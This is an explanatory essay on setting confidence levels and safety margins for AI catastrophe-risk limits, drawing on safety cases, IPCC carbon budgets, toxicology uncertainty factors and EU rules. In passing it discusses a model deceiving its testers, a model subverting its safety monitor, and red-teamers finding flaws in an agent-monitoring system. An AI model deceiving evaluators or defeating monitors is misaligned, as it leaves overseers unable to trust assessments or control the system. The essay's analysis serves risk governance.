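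An ordinary software fault doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing the program, unless the test setup triggers or hides it. Testers using the methods above for aircraft and reactors could therefore make their trials representative by choosing realistic inputs. If a model might behave differently under test, more trials of the same kind add very little confidence. A developer would do better to look for evidence that holds however the model behaves, such as limits on what it can access.

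### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which a system's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more per year. The developer would also explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion. Under the worst-case rule, its doubt about the whole argument would have to be below 1 in 10 million.

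*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate the confidence in part of a real template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That part claims that people would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on three pieces of evidence and four supporting assumptions, and all seven must hold.

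If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole claim requires a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%, for each of the seven. A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence. Each component's doubt can then be at most 5% / 7, or about 0.7%, which again requires a probability of about 99.3%. When Barrett and colleagues used lower illustrative probabilities, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three pieces of evidence, the product fell to 20% and the cautious method gave zero.

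A full safety case has many more components. With 100 of them, each would need about 99.95% confidence to support 95% overall. The stricter worst-case rule requires 99.991% confidence for a claim of 1 in 100,000, so each component of even the seven-part fragment would have to be about 99.9987% certain. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach even 99.3% for each component, especially for claims about the future.

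Their result depends on an argument in which every step has to be right. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion would help, as Ord and colleagues also suggest. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 1 in 8,000 with three arguments and 1 in 160,000 with four. But arguments about one AI model tend to share assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that the model has deceived its testers, and this would undermine all four arguments, the chance that they are all wrong can't fall below 1%, however many such arguments the developer adds.

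Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on the developer's failure to find problems at deployment. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing is only one step. This fits the calculations above, in which a well-founded prior belief greatly reduced the number of trials needed. But Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies. Good development practice justifies strong confidence only if the same practice has a record of producing safe systems, and AI developers have no long record of that kind for their most capable models.

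Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in AI safety cases. They still think assessing it is useful, because putting numbers on the components of a safety case shows which doubts matter most. A developer can then work on the weakest component first.

### What developers say about their confidence

Anthropic has published its conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

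In February 2026, Anthropic similarly argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. METR had access to some non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. A poorly supported claim can still be true, so this doesn't show that the risk was high. In the terms used above, METR's finding increases the doubt *x* without giving a new value for *y*.

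METR was more positive about Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, finding the evidence generally clear but wanting more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

"Very low" is neither a probability nor a confidence level, so a reader can't tell whether it meets the limit. OpenAI's proposal on safety cases for training, described earlier, has a similar problem.

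Outside reviewers can at least check whether particular parts of an argument hold. METR's *Updates* page reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A safety case that relied on the monitoring would have contained those flaws. A regulator should be less confident that none remain after learning how quickly two people found these.

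To make a verdict such as "very low" comparable with a limit, a developer would have to give three numbers: the risk if its argument is sound, the chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk if it is unsound. If these are 1 in 100,000, 1% and 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,100, which narrowly exceeds the limit. A reviewer could then say which numbers it disputes and by how much.

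## Carbon budgets: a limit stated with its probability

Climate policy, like the rules for the New Mexico waste repository, pairs a limit with a stated probability. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. No government can regulate temperature directly, so scientists convert the temperature limit into the amount of carbon dioxide the world may still emit.

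The best-known carbon budgets come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) defines a carbon budget as the largest total of net carbon dioxide emissions that would keep warming to a given level with a given probability. Under this definition, a budget for 1.5°C must state the probability of keeping warming to that level.

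### From a temperature to tonnes

A temperature limit can be converted into a carbon budget because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. As the gas builds up, each further tonne traps less additional heat, but the ocean also becomes less able to absorb heat and carbon. These two effects roughly cancel, according to the IPCC. The best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

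Scientists update the IPCC's figures every year. Their calculation for 1.5°C from the start of 2026 goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with 1.5°C and subtract the 1.24°C of warming that people had caused on average over 2016–2025. That leaves 0.26°C.
2. Subtract 0.10°C for the future effect of everything other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and air pollution. That leaves 0.16°C.
3. Subtract any warming that would still occur after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. The central estimate for this is zero.
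4. Divide 0.16°C by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, which gives about 356 billion tonnes.
5. Subtract the 213 billion tonnes that the world emitted between the middle of that decade and its end, and another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

The result is about 136 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the small difference is probably due to rounding.

This budget gives only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, because it uses the middle estimate of warming per tonne. The IPCC considers it likely that 1,000 billion tonnes cause between 0.27°C and 0.63°C of warming. If that range covers the middle two-thirds of a bell curve, there is an 83% chance that the true value is below 0.63°C. Using 0.63°C in step 4 gives 254 billion tonnes, and subtracting the same 220 billion leaves 34 billion. The published budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C is 30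 billion tonnes.

### The price of confidence

The table gives the remaining budgets for 1.5°C in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2020 (IPCC, 2021) | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| From 2026 (annual update) | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |

In the IPCC's table, raising the chance of staying within 1.5°C from 50% to 83% cuts the carbon budget by 40%, from 500 to 300 billion tonnes. That 200-billion-tonne difference equals almost five years of emissions at the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year.

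Raising the probability of staying below 1.5°C now removes a larger share of the remaining budget than before. From 2026, the same step from 50% to 83% cuts the budget by 77%. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a dashboard of the annual update, estimates that the world will use up the 83% budget before the end of 2026. Neither row has a column for 95%, but the bell-curve calculation above gives about minus 10 billion tonnes, which would mean that the 95% budget had already been used up.

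### How far revisions have moved the budget

The IPCC first published carbon budgets in 2013. RealClimate (2021) reports that, after adjusting for emissions since then, the 2021 budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was about 300 billion tonnes larger than the 2013 budget, though almost the same as the 2018 one. Better methods thus changed the budget by more than the 200 billion tonne difference between the 2021 budgets for a 50% and an 83% chance. A probability calculated with one method doesn't include the chance that scientists will later replace that method.

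Since then, revisions have lowered the budget. Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, put the 50% budget at about 250 billion tonnes as of January 2023, half of what the IPCC had given for 2020. By the start of 2026 it had fallen to 130 billion.

Emissions explain about 250 billion tonnes of the 370 billion fall in the budget. Most of the rest, about 100 billion, comes from better modelling of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. Aerosols cool the planet, so cleaning up the air reveals warming they had hidden. A higher estimate of warming to date cut the budget by a few tens of billions more. In the latest year, however, the budget hardly fell because a revised warming estimate largely offset another year's emissions, according to Climate Change Tracker.

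Lamboll and colleagues point out that small changes in the calculation can change a small budget by a large proportion. A revision of 100 billion tonnes equals a fifth of the 2020 budget but more than three-quarters of the 2026 budget.

### What the percentages leave out

The percentages in the IPCC's table mainly reflect uncertainty about warming per tonne, plus some feedbacks. In its notes to the table, IPCC lists further uncertainties, which the percentages cover only partly or not at all:

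- Past warming could change the budget by 550 billion tonnes in either direction, and the climate's response to other gases could change it by 220 billion. The percentages partly cover both.
- Warming after net zero could change it by 420 billion tonnes in either direction, and errors in recent emissions data by 20 billion. The percentages cover neither.

An extra 420 billion tonnes of uncertainty is large compared with a budget of 500 billion. If this range also covers the middle two-thirds of the possibilities and is independent of the uncertainty in warming per tonne, combining the two widens the spread from about 200 to about 465 billion tonnes on either side. The chance that emitting 300 billion tonnes keeps warming below 1.5°C then falls from 83% to about 66%. When the annual update included the missing uncertainties, some of the budgets for low temperature limits and high confidence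 turned negative, which would mean that the world has already emitted too much.

A separate column in the IPCC's table shows how much the budget depends on people's choices about other gases, rather than on gaps in scientific knowledge. Depending on how far they cut those emissions, the budget could be higher or lower by 220 billion tonnes or more. The 2026 figures assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four-fifths. A government that adopts a 67% budget and then fails to cut methane no longer has a 67% chance of staying within the temperature limit.

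Estimates of AI risk depend on similar choices, such as whether a developer keeps its safeguards in place or whether a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards. The IPCC's practice of showing such choices separately would suit AI too, because a developer could otherwise claim high confidence by assuming that everyone will behave well.

A 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C expresses how strongly the evidence supports a range of values for warming per tonne, and experts have to judge how to weigh that evidence. It is not a frequency, because nobody can run the Earth a hundred times and count the outcomes. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is reassessing warming per tonne before the next round of IPCC reports by combining several lines of evidence with expert elicitation. SaferAI's Delphi study of ransomware also relied on structured expert judgement, but climate experts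 have far more measurements to constrain their answers.

### A 67% budget in court

Scientists can supply the columns of such a table, but someone still has to choose which column to use. In Germany, that choice became part of a constitutional case. Complainants argued that the Federal Climate Change Act, which set annual emission amounts up to 2030, did too little. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide what weight to give a national carbon budget.

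An environmental advisory council had calculated that budget from the IPCC's 2018 figures. The council aimed for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. This came to 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Act allowed slightly more than 6 billion tonnes by 2030, which would leave less than 1 billion for all later years.

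The court accepted the council's methods as sound but considered the result too uncertain to serve as an exact numerical benchmark. The IPCC's 2018 budget for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 420 billion tonnes of CO2, and uncertainty about the climate's response alone could raise or lower it by 400 billion. Dividing the global budget among countries also required value judgements. The court therefore could not find that the Act's emission amounts breached the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate.

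The German government argued that the estimates were too uncertain to draw conclusions from. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the true budget could just as well be smaller as larger, and that when damage may be irreversible, lawmakers must consider even indications of it, if they are reliable enough. It held part of the Act unconstitutional on other grounds. The Act allowed Germany to use up so much of the budget by 2030 that people might later face drastic restrictions on their freedom, and it made too little provision for the years after 2030.

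The judges discussed whether 1.75°C was strict enough and how to calculate Germany's share, but they took the 67% from the council's calculation as given. A different percentage would have changed Germany's budget considerably. Under the IPCC's figures from later that year, which are for the slightly stricter limit of 1.7°C, 1.1% of the global budget gives Germany 9.4 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within the limit, 7.7 billion for 67% and 6.1 billion for 83%. After the 6 billion tonnes allowed by 2030, Germany would have more than 3 billion left at 50% and almost nothing at 83%.

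The ruling suggests a use for risk estimates that are too rough for a pass-or-fail test. A regulator who couldn't show that an AI system breached a limit might still rely on a credible estimate to require precautions, especially against irreversible harms.

### What an AI limit can borrow

Lawmakers could copy the format. An AI law might require 83% confidence that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Assessors would then publish a row of figures like the IPCC's. The table shows such a row for a system with a median risk of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 30, assuming a lognormal distribution.

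| Confidence that the true risk is lower | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

This system would comply if the law required 83% confidence but not if it required 95%. Publishing the whole row would let lawmakers choose the confidence level, much as the NRC wants decision-makers, rather than its analysts, to decide how cautious to be.

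However, the percentage means different things in the two cases. The climate limit is a temperature, so an 83% budget leaves a 17% chance that warming will exceed it. The AI limit is a probability, so 83% confidence leaves a 17% chance that the true probability of catastrophe is higher than the law allows. Like the upper-bound test, this percentage doesn't restrict how far the true probability could be above the legal limit.

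That omission is tolerable in the carbon calculation because warming per tonne varies within fairly narrow limits. Suppose the world emits the full 130 billion tonnes of the 50% budget and warming per tonne is at its 95th percentile, about 0.76°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Warming would then reach about 1.6°C, leaving aside the uncertainties that the percentages omit. But if an AI system's median risk is exactly at the limit and the error factor is 100, its 95th-percentile risk is 100 times the limit. An AI law that used the IPCC's format would therefore still need to require a check of the mean risk.

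The numbers in the row are harder to apply to AI. Climate scientists know what to count and roughly how much warming each tonne adds. The IPCC reports support for this relation between emissions and warming up to total emissions of about 7,300 billion tonnes, three times what people had emitted by 2019, and expects it to break down at very high or very low rates of emission. Nobody has measured how much a unit of computing power or a point on a benchmark adds to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

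AI also has no running total like the one for carbon dioxide emissions. By 2019, people had emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 240 billion, and warmed the planet by about 1.07°C. Each year of emissions and temperature records helps scientists correct the budget, but a year without an AI catastrophe provides very little information about a risk of 1 in 10,000. AI risk also builds up differently, because a developer that withdraws a model it hosts removes most of that model's future risk, while the carbon dioxide from a closed power station keeps warming the planet.

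Finally, the German court could rely on the IPCC because both sides did. The complainants thought its estimates might be too generous, but neither side doubted that they reliably reflected current science. No institution is trusted like that on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a developer that disliked one panel's figures could commission another panel. The AI estimates in the running example also differ by a factor of 10,000, while the IPCC's 17% and 83% budgets from 2020 differ by a factor of three.

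## Safety factors and uncertainty factors

A regulator who cannot attach a defensible confidence level to a risk estimate can still require the estimate to lie well below the limit. Engineers and toxicologists have long done this by multiplying an expected danger, or dividing a permitted level, by a fixed number that allows for gaps in knowledge. This creates a guard band whose width comes from a general rule instead of a calculation for each case.

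### Loads and doses

In engineering, the safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designers expect. US rules for large airliners generally set it at 1.5, so a wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. European building codes split the factor between load and strength. A designer typically multiplies the weight of people and furniture by 1.5 and divides the strength of the concrete by 1.5, which gives 2.25 overall.

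Toxicologists set a limit for people by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by a safety factor. Lehman and Fitzhugh (1954), of the US Food and Drug Administration, defended a factor of 100 for food additives in *100-Fold Margin of Safety*. They argued that people might be more sensitive than the animals, that people differ from one another, that some are ill, and that additives might act together. With this factor, if the highest dose that caused no observed harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

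Later toxicologists interpreted the factor of 100 as two factors of 10 multiplied together, one for extrapolating from animals to people and one for differences among people. In the 1990s Andrew Renwick proposed dividing each factor of 10 into smaller factors, and the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a version of his scheme. Regulators also apply extra factors when studies are missing.

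| Gap in knowledge | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| Animals to people: how much of the chemical reaches the tissue | 4 |
| Animals to people: how strongly the tissue reacts | 2.5 |
| Among people: how much reaches the tissue | 3.2 |
| Among people: how strongly it reacts | 3.2 |
| Only a short study, used for lifetime exposure | Up to 10 |
| Even the lowest dose tested caused harm | Up to 10 |
| Important studies missing | Up to 10 |

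Because the factor is subdivided, assessors can replace one default value at a time as evidence becomes available. If measurements show that the same dose leaves equal amounts of a chemical in rat and human tissue, the 4 becomes 1 and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. For pesticides in food, a 1996 US law requires an extra factor of ten to protect children unless reliable data show that a different factor is safe, which gives manufacturers a reason to do the missing studies.

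Toxicologists also limit how far they multiply uncertainty factors. A 2002 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency advised against a combined uncertainty factor above 3,000, and against setting any reference dose that would need a full factor of ten for four or more gaps in the evidence. A reference dose based on so little evidence mostly reflects the default factors, even though it looks like a finding.

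Regulators can't simply apply any of these numbers to AI. Dividing a harmless dose by 100 gives a dose that toxicologists expect to be harmless, not a probability of harm. The factor also relies on knowing something about how dose relates to effect, at least that less of a chemical is usually safer. An AI regulator has no harmless level of capability to start from.

### What a factor covers that a calculation misses

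A safety factor can still be useful when engineers can calculate the probability that a beam will fail, because the calculation may omit some causes of failure. In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson list five things that a safety factor guards against: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often put probabilities on the loads and materials. They can seldom do so for the other three, and leaving those out of the calculation amounts to assuming they are impossible.

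A hypothetical beam shows how much this can matter. Its load and strength are both normally distributed. The load has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the strength has a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a design error halves the strength.

| Safety factor | Calculated chance of failure | Chance of failure with the possible mistake |
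|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 360 | About 1 in 270 |
| 2 | 1 in 260,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | Less than 1 in a billion | About 1 in 360,000 |

When the possible mistake is taken into account, a factor of 3 makes the beam about 180 times safer than a factor of 2, because a beam built with a factor of 3 can lose half its strength and still carry the load. The calculation alone would not justify the extra concrete, since it treats a factor of 2 as ample. The engineer didn't need to know what the mistake would be, or how likely it was, to protect against it.

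That advantage depends on the margin being physical. Extra concrete helps against nearly any error that weakens the beam. Multiplying a calculated AI risk by 10 before comparing it with the limit makes the test harder to pass but doesn't change the system itself, and the developer may pass by revising the risk model. Closer equivalents of extra concrete would be safeguards that still hold when one of them fails, or tighter limits on access than the calculation requires.

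### Deriving a factor from past error

People who have made many similar estimates and later learned the true values can use that record to set a factor. Each estimate is scored by the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of the true value to the estimate, so an estimate ten times too low scores 1 and one ten times too high scores −1. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.7, then 95% of them lie below 1.645 × 0.7, or 1.15. Since 10^1.15 is about 14, multiplying each estimate by 14 would have given a figure at least as high as the true value in 95% of cases. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the highest acceptable estimate is therefore about 1 in 140,000 a year.

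This calculation assumes that the estimates are right on average. If they are typically half the true value, the factor doubles to 28. The calculation also assumes a record long enough to reveal the scatter, and a short record requires a larger factor. The next table uses the standard formula for predicting one more case from a sample. In every row, the past scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.7.

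| Past cases | Factor needed to cover the next case with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 230 |
| 5 | 43 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 30 | 16 |
| Very many | 14 |

A regulator with three past cases needs a factor 16 times larger than one with a long record, even though the errors look the same size. Most of that difference is gone by the tenth case, so keeping a systematic record helps early on.

The factor of 14 applies when a regulator compares the 95th percentile with the limit, because it converts a median estimate into that percentile. A regulator who follows the earlier advice to compare the mean with the limit needs a factor of only 3.7, the ratio of mean to median for the same scatter. If the developer has already reported a mean or an upper bound that includes these errors, applying the factor again counts the same uncertainty twice.

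### How caution compounds

Double counting is easy to spot when someone applies a factor to a finished estimate, but much harder when the caution is built into the inputs. For example, an AI risk model might multiply five inputs: the number of capable groups, the attempts each one makes, the chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that the attack works and the chance that it kills more than 50 people. If the assessor uses the 95th percentile for each input, and that is ten times the median, the result is 10⁵, or 100,000, times the median risk.

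If the inputs are independent, the true 95th percentile is far lower. When inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If each input follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of the product is therefore 10^√5 (about 172) times the median.

| Inputs | All inputs at their 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the product |
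|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times the median | 26 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 54 times |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 172 times |

The assessor wanted 95% confidence, but the true risk would exceed her figure in only about 1 in 8,500 cases. To get 95% confidence with five inputs, she should set each at about its 77th percentile, which is 2.8 times the median.

Compounding doesn't always make an assessment too strict. If one hidden cause raises all five inputs together, 100,000 is the right multiple.

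### Two ways of making a margin explicit

Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the inquiry report. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. The managers' estimate would have needed a safety factor of about 1,500 to match that rate.

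NASA's *System Safety Handbook* now calls for an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks, separate from the risk that analysts have calculated. A new system needs a larger allowance than one that has flown often, since flights expose faults that engineers then fix. The allowance takes up part of the permitted risk. With an AI limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, for instance, a regulator might reserve half for routes to harm that nobody has listed, leaving 1 in 20,000 for the listed routes combined.

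Adding an allowance works better than multiplying by a factor when the concern is that the assessment has missed a route to harm. If a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10 million from the listed routes, a factor of 14 raises it to about 1 in 700,000, still well within the limit. But an assessor who adds 1 in 1,000 for unlisted routes, as in an earlier example, should fail the system whatever the calculated risk from the listed ones. The weakness is that someone has to choose the allowance, and AI has no record comparable to the Space Shuttle's 135 flights to check it against.

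US levee standards combine a fixed safety margin with a required level of confidence. To count as protection on federal flood insurance maps, a levee normally has to stand at least 3 feet above the level of a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Guidance from the Army Corps of Engineers, which evaluates many levees, also requires 90% assurance that the levee would contain that flood. If the assurance reaches 95%, the margin can be as low as 2 feet.

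The uncertainty in the flood level determines which requirement sets the levee's height. When the standard deviation of the flood level estimate is 1 foot, 95% assurance requires only 1.6 feet of margin, so the 2-foot minimum sets the height. When the standard deviation is 4 feet, 90% assurance requires 5.1 feet, so a levee with a 3-foot margin doesn't meet the assurance requirement.

An AI rule could have the same two parts. For example, it could require 90% confidence that the risk is below the limit and an estimate at least five times below the limit. A developer that reports a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten would need a factor of 7.9 to meet the confidence requirement. One that reports an implausibly precise 0.1 would need a factor of only 1.3, but the fixed minimum would raise this to 5. Understating the uncertainty in this way would therefore lower the required factor from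 7.9 to 5, rather than to 1.3 as it would under the confidence requirement alone.

### The EU's margin without a size

The EU already requires a margin for AI, at least from companies that follow its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models. Signatories decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable by applying criteria set in advance, mostly tiers of capability, and must incorporate a safety margin when they do. The margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

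- Sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessments themselves, including under-elicitation, which means that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.
- Safeguards, which people or the model itself might circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

The list usefully separates gaps that need different evidence, much as toxicologists did, and companies could read its reference to historical accuracy as an invitation to derive a factor from past error. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Signatories may also express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be divided by a numeric factor such as 14. A company could still act as though the model had reached the next tier up, but the protection this gives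 depends on how far apart the company has set its tiers.

Because the companies also set their own thresholds, a developer could adopt a factor of 14 and cancel its effect by setting a threshold 14 times as high. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that requiring companies to define the tiers beforehand offers some protection, because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Companies should also have to set the margin beforehand.

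Before releasing a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision, describes the margins and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The public may see none of this because, according to CSET, companies only have to publish summaries under limited conditions, such as when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market.

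*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, finds that developers often leave out a safety margin. It concludes that their decisions therefore fail to account for errors in assessment, weak safeguards or unexpected changes in the sources of risk. The review does not report how many developers do this.

The EU has since gained the power to ask about this. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First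 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients.

In November the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The answers would be directly relevant to the margin, since an incident that an assessment failed to anticipate is evidence of how wrong such assessments can be. The Commission is not reported to have asked for a margin of any particular size.

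Critics doubt that questions will be enough. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, say that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public taxonomy that would expose companies' safety decisions without dictating them. Disclosure would be a useful start for margins, because a company that had to publish "we used a factor of 1" would have to defend that choice. But companies could still choose different factors for the same kind of risk.

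### Buffers measured in computing power

Some developers once quantified their safety margins in computing power. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a buffer large enough that a model that passed the tests would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and an "adequate" buffer, but did not state the buffer's size.

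The arithmetic behind Anthropic's numbers was sensible. Compute could increase up to fourfold between tests, so a sixfold margin left a further factor of 1.5 for error. But it was hard to know whether a given model was a factor of six away from danger, because that requires a reliable forecast of what more compute will do. Models can also improve after training, through better tools and prompts, so both companies scheduled extra tests as time passed.

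*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme, which borrows from the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The scheme multiplies a model's effective compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Models with a higher result need larger buffers, in the form of controls such as isolation from networks, slower deployment and independent audits. Unlike a factor applied to an estimate, these controls would change the system's exposure. The requirements would also tighten when capabilities across the industry advance quickly.

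Less-tested models would need larger buffers too. Mehta counts hours of adversarial testing and weights them by the testers' independence and access. If testers are equally independent, an hour through an ordinary public interface counts for a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders". Nobody has shown how much an hour of testing reduces the risk. Until somebody does, the buffers can be used to rank models but not to show that any of them meets a numeric limit.

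### What data could set a factor for AI

The Code's three areas suggest what a regulator would have to measure. For changes in the sources of risk, the regulator needs the risk's growth rate and the time between assessments. If the risk doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, the risk just before a new assessment is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the last assessed level.

To estimate errors of assessment, developers could retest old models with newer methods and record how much more the models can do than the earlier tests showed. There is already a little evidence about errors in forecasts. When Jones and colleagues forecast rare model behaviour, 86% of their forecasts in one setting were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.68, which implies a factor of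 13. Across all settings for that task, 72% of forecasts were that close, which implies a factor of about 33. Both factors apply to only one input to a risk model.

For safeguards, the record would show how often a developer expected them to fail and how often outside attackers got through. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, and assessment errors have one of 0.7. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.7²), or 0.86, and the factor for 95% confidence is 26. Growth is expected, not a random error, so its full factor of 2.8 applies, and the total is 26 × 2.8, or about 73. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable estimate would be about 1 in 730,000. Multiplying separate 95% factors for assessment and safeguards would repeat the compounding error and lower it to about 1 in 2.7 million.

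Safeguards may not fail in this gradual way, though. A model that learns to subvert its monitor may defeat it completely, and a bell curve describes that kind of failure poorly. In the first section's example, a possible hidden flaw raised the overall risk a hundredfold, and the size of that increase depended almost entirely on how likely and how serious the flaw was. An assessor should estimate the flaw's probability and severity directly and use the general factor only for ordinary errors.

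Collecting the data is partly an administrative task. Signatories to the Code must update their reports when incidents or new methods suggest that an assessment was materially inaccurate, and each of these updates is a recorded error. The AI Office has also said that data from real use can feed into risk assessment, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. But a record made only of updates would exaggerate the scatter, because it would leave out the assessments that proved right. It might also miss some underestimates because developers never noticed them. The Office would need every estimate, filed before release, along with what people later learned.

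The estimates would also need to measure the same thing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare between providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If ten developers each contribute one case and use different methods, the result may be closer to ten separate samples than to a single sample of ten cases. The table of past cases shows how quickly the required factor grows when the sample is small.

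Even a complete record would cover only the steps that happen often enough to check: capabilities, break-ins, misuse and near misses. It would contain no cases of the last step, from a serious incident to a catastrophe. A regulator could set a default factor for that step, as US law does for children's exposure to pesticides, and require the developer to justify any reduction. The regulator should label the factor a policy choice, since nobody has measured it.

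## How often stated uncertainty ranges have proved too narrow

AI has hardly any past risk estimates to check against outcomes, but other fields have kept such records for decades. Those records show how often the true value fell outside a confidently stated range.

### Scoring a range

A 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the true value should fall outside it one time in ten. A single miss doesn't show that an assessor's ranges are too narrow. Over 20 questions, an assessor with accurate ranges will miss two on average and has only about a 1% chance of missing six or more.

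An assessor could cheat by giving nine enormous ranges and one tiny one. About 90% of the ranges would contain the true value, but they would be uninformative. Careful studies therefore also score how narrow the ranges are.

Nobody can check a stated range for the annual probability of an AI catastrophe against the true value. The evidence below mostly concerns quantities that people could eventually measure or count. Applying it to AI assumes that experts are no better at judging their uncertainty when they never learn the answer, which seems safe.

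The first large laboratory tests date from 1969, when Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time (*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*). The ranges contained it about a third of the time. Later experiments found much the same, and 98% ranges, which should miss the true value 2% of the time, typically missed it between 20% and nearly 50% of the time.

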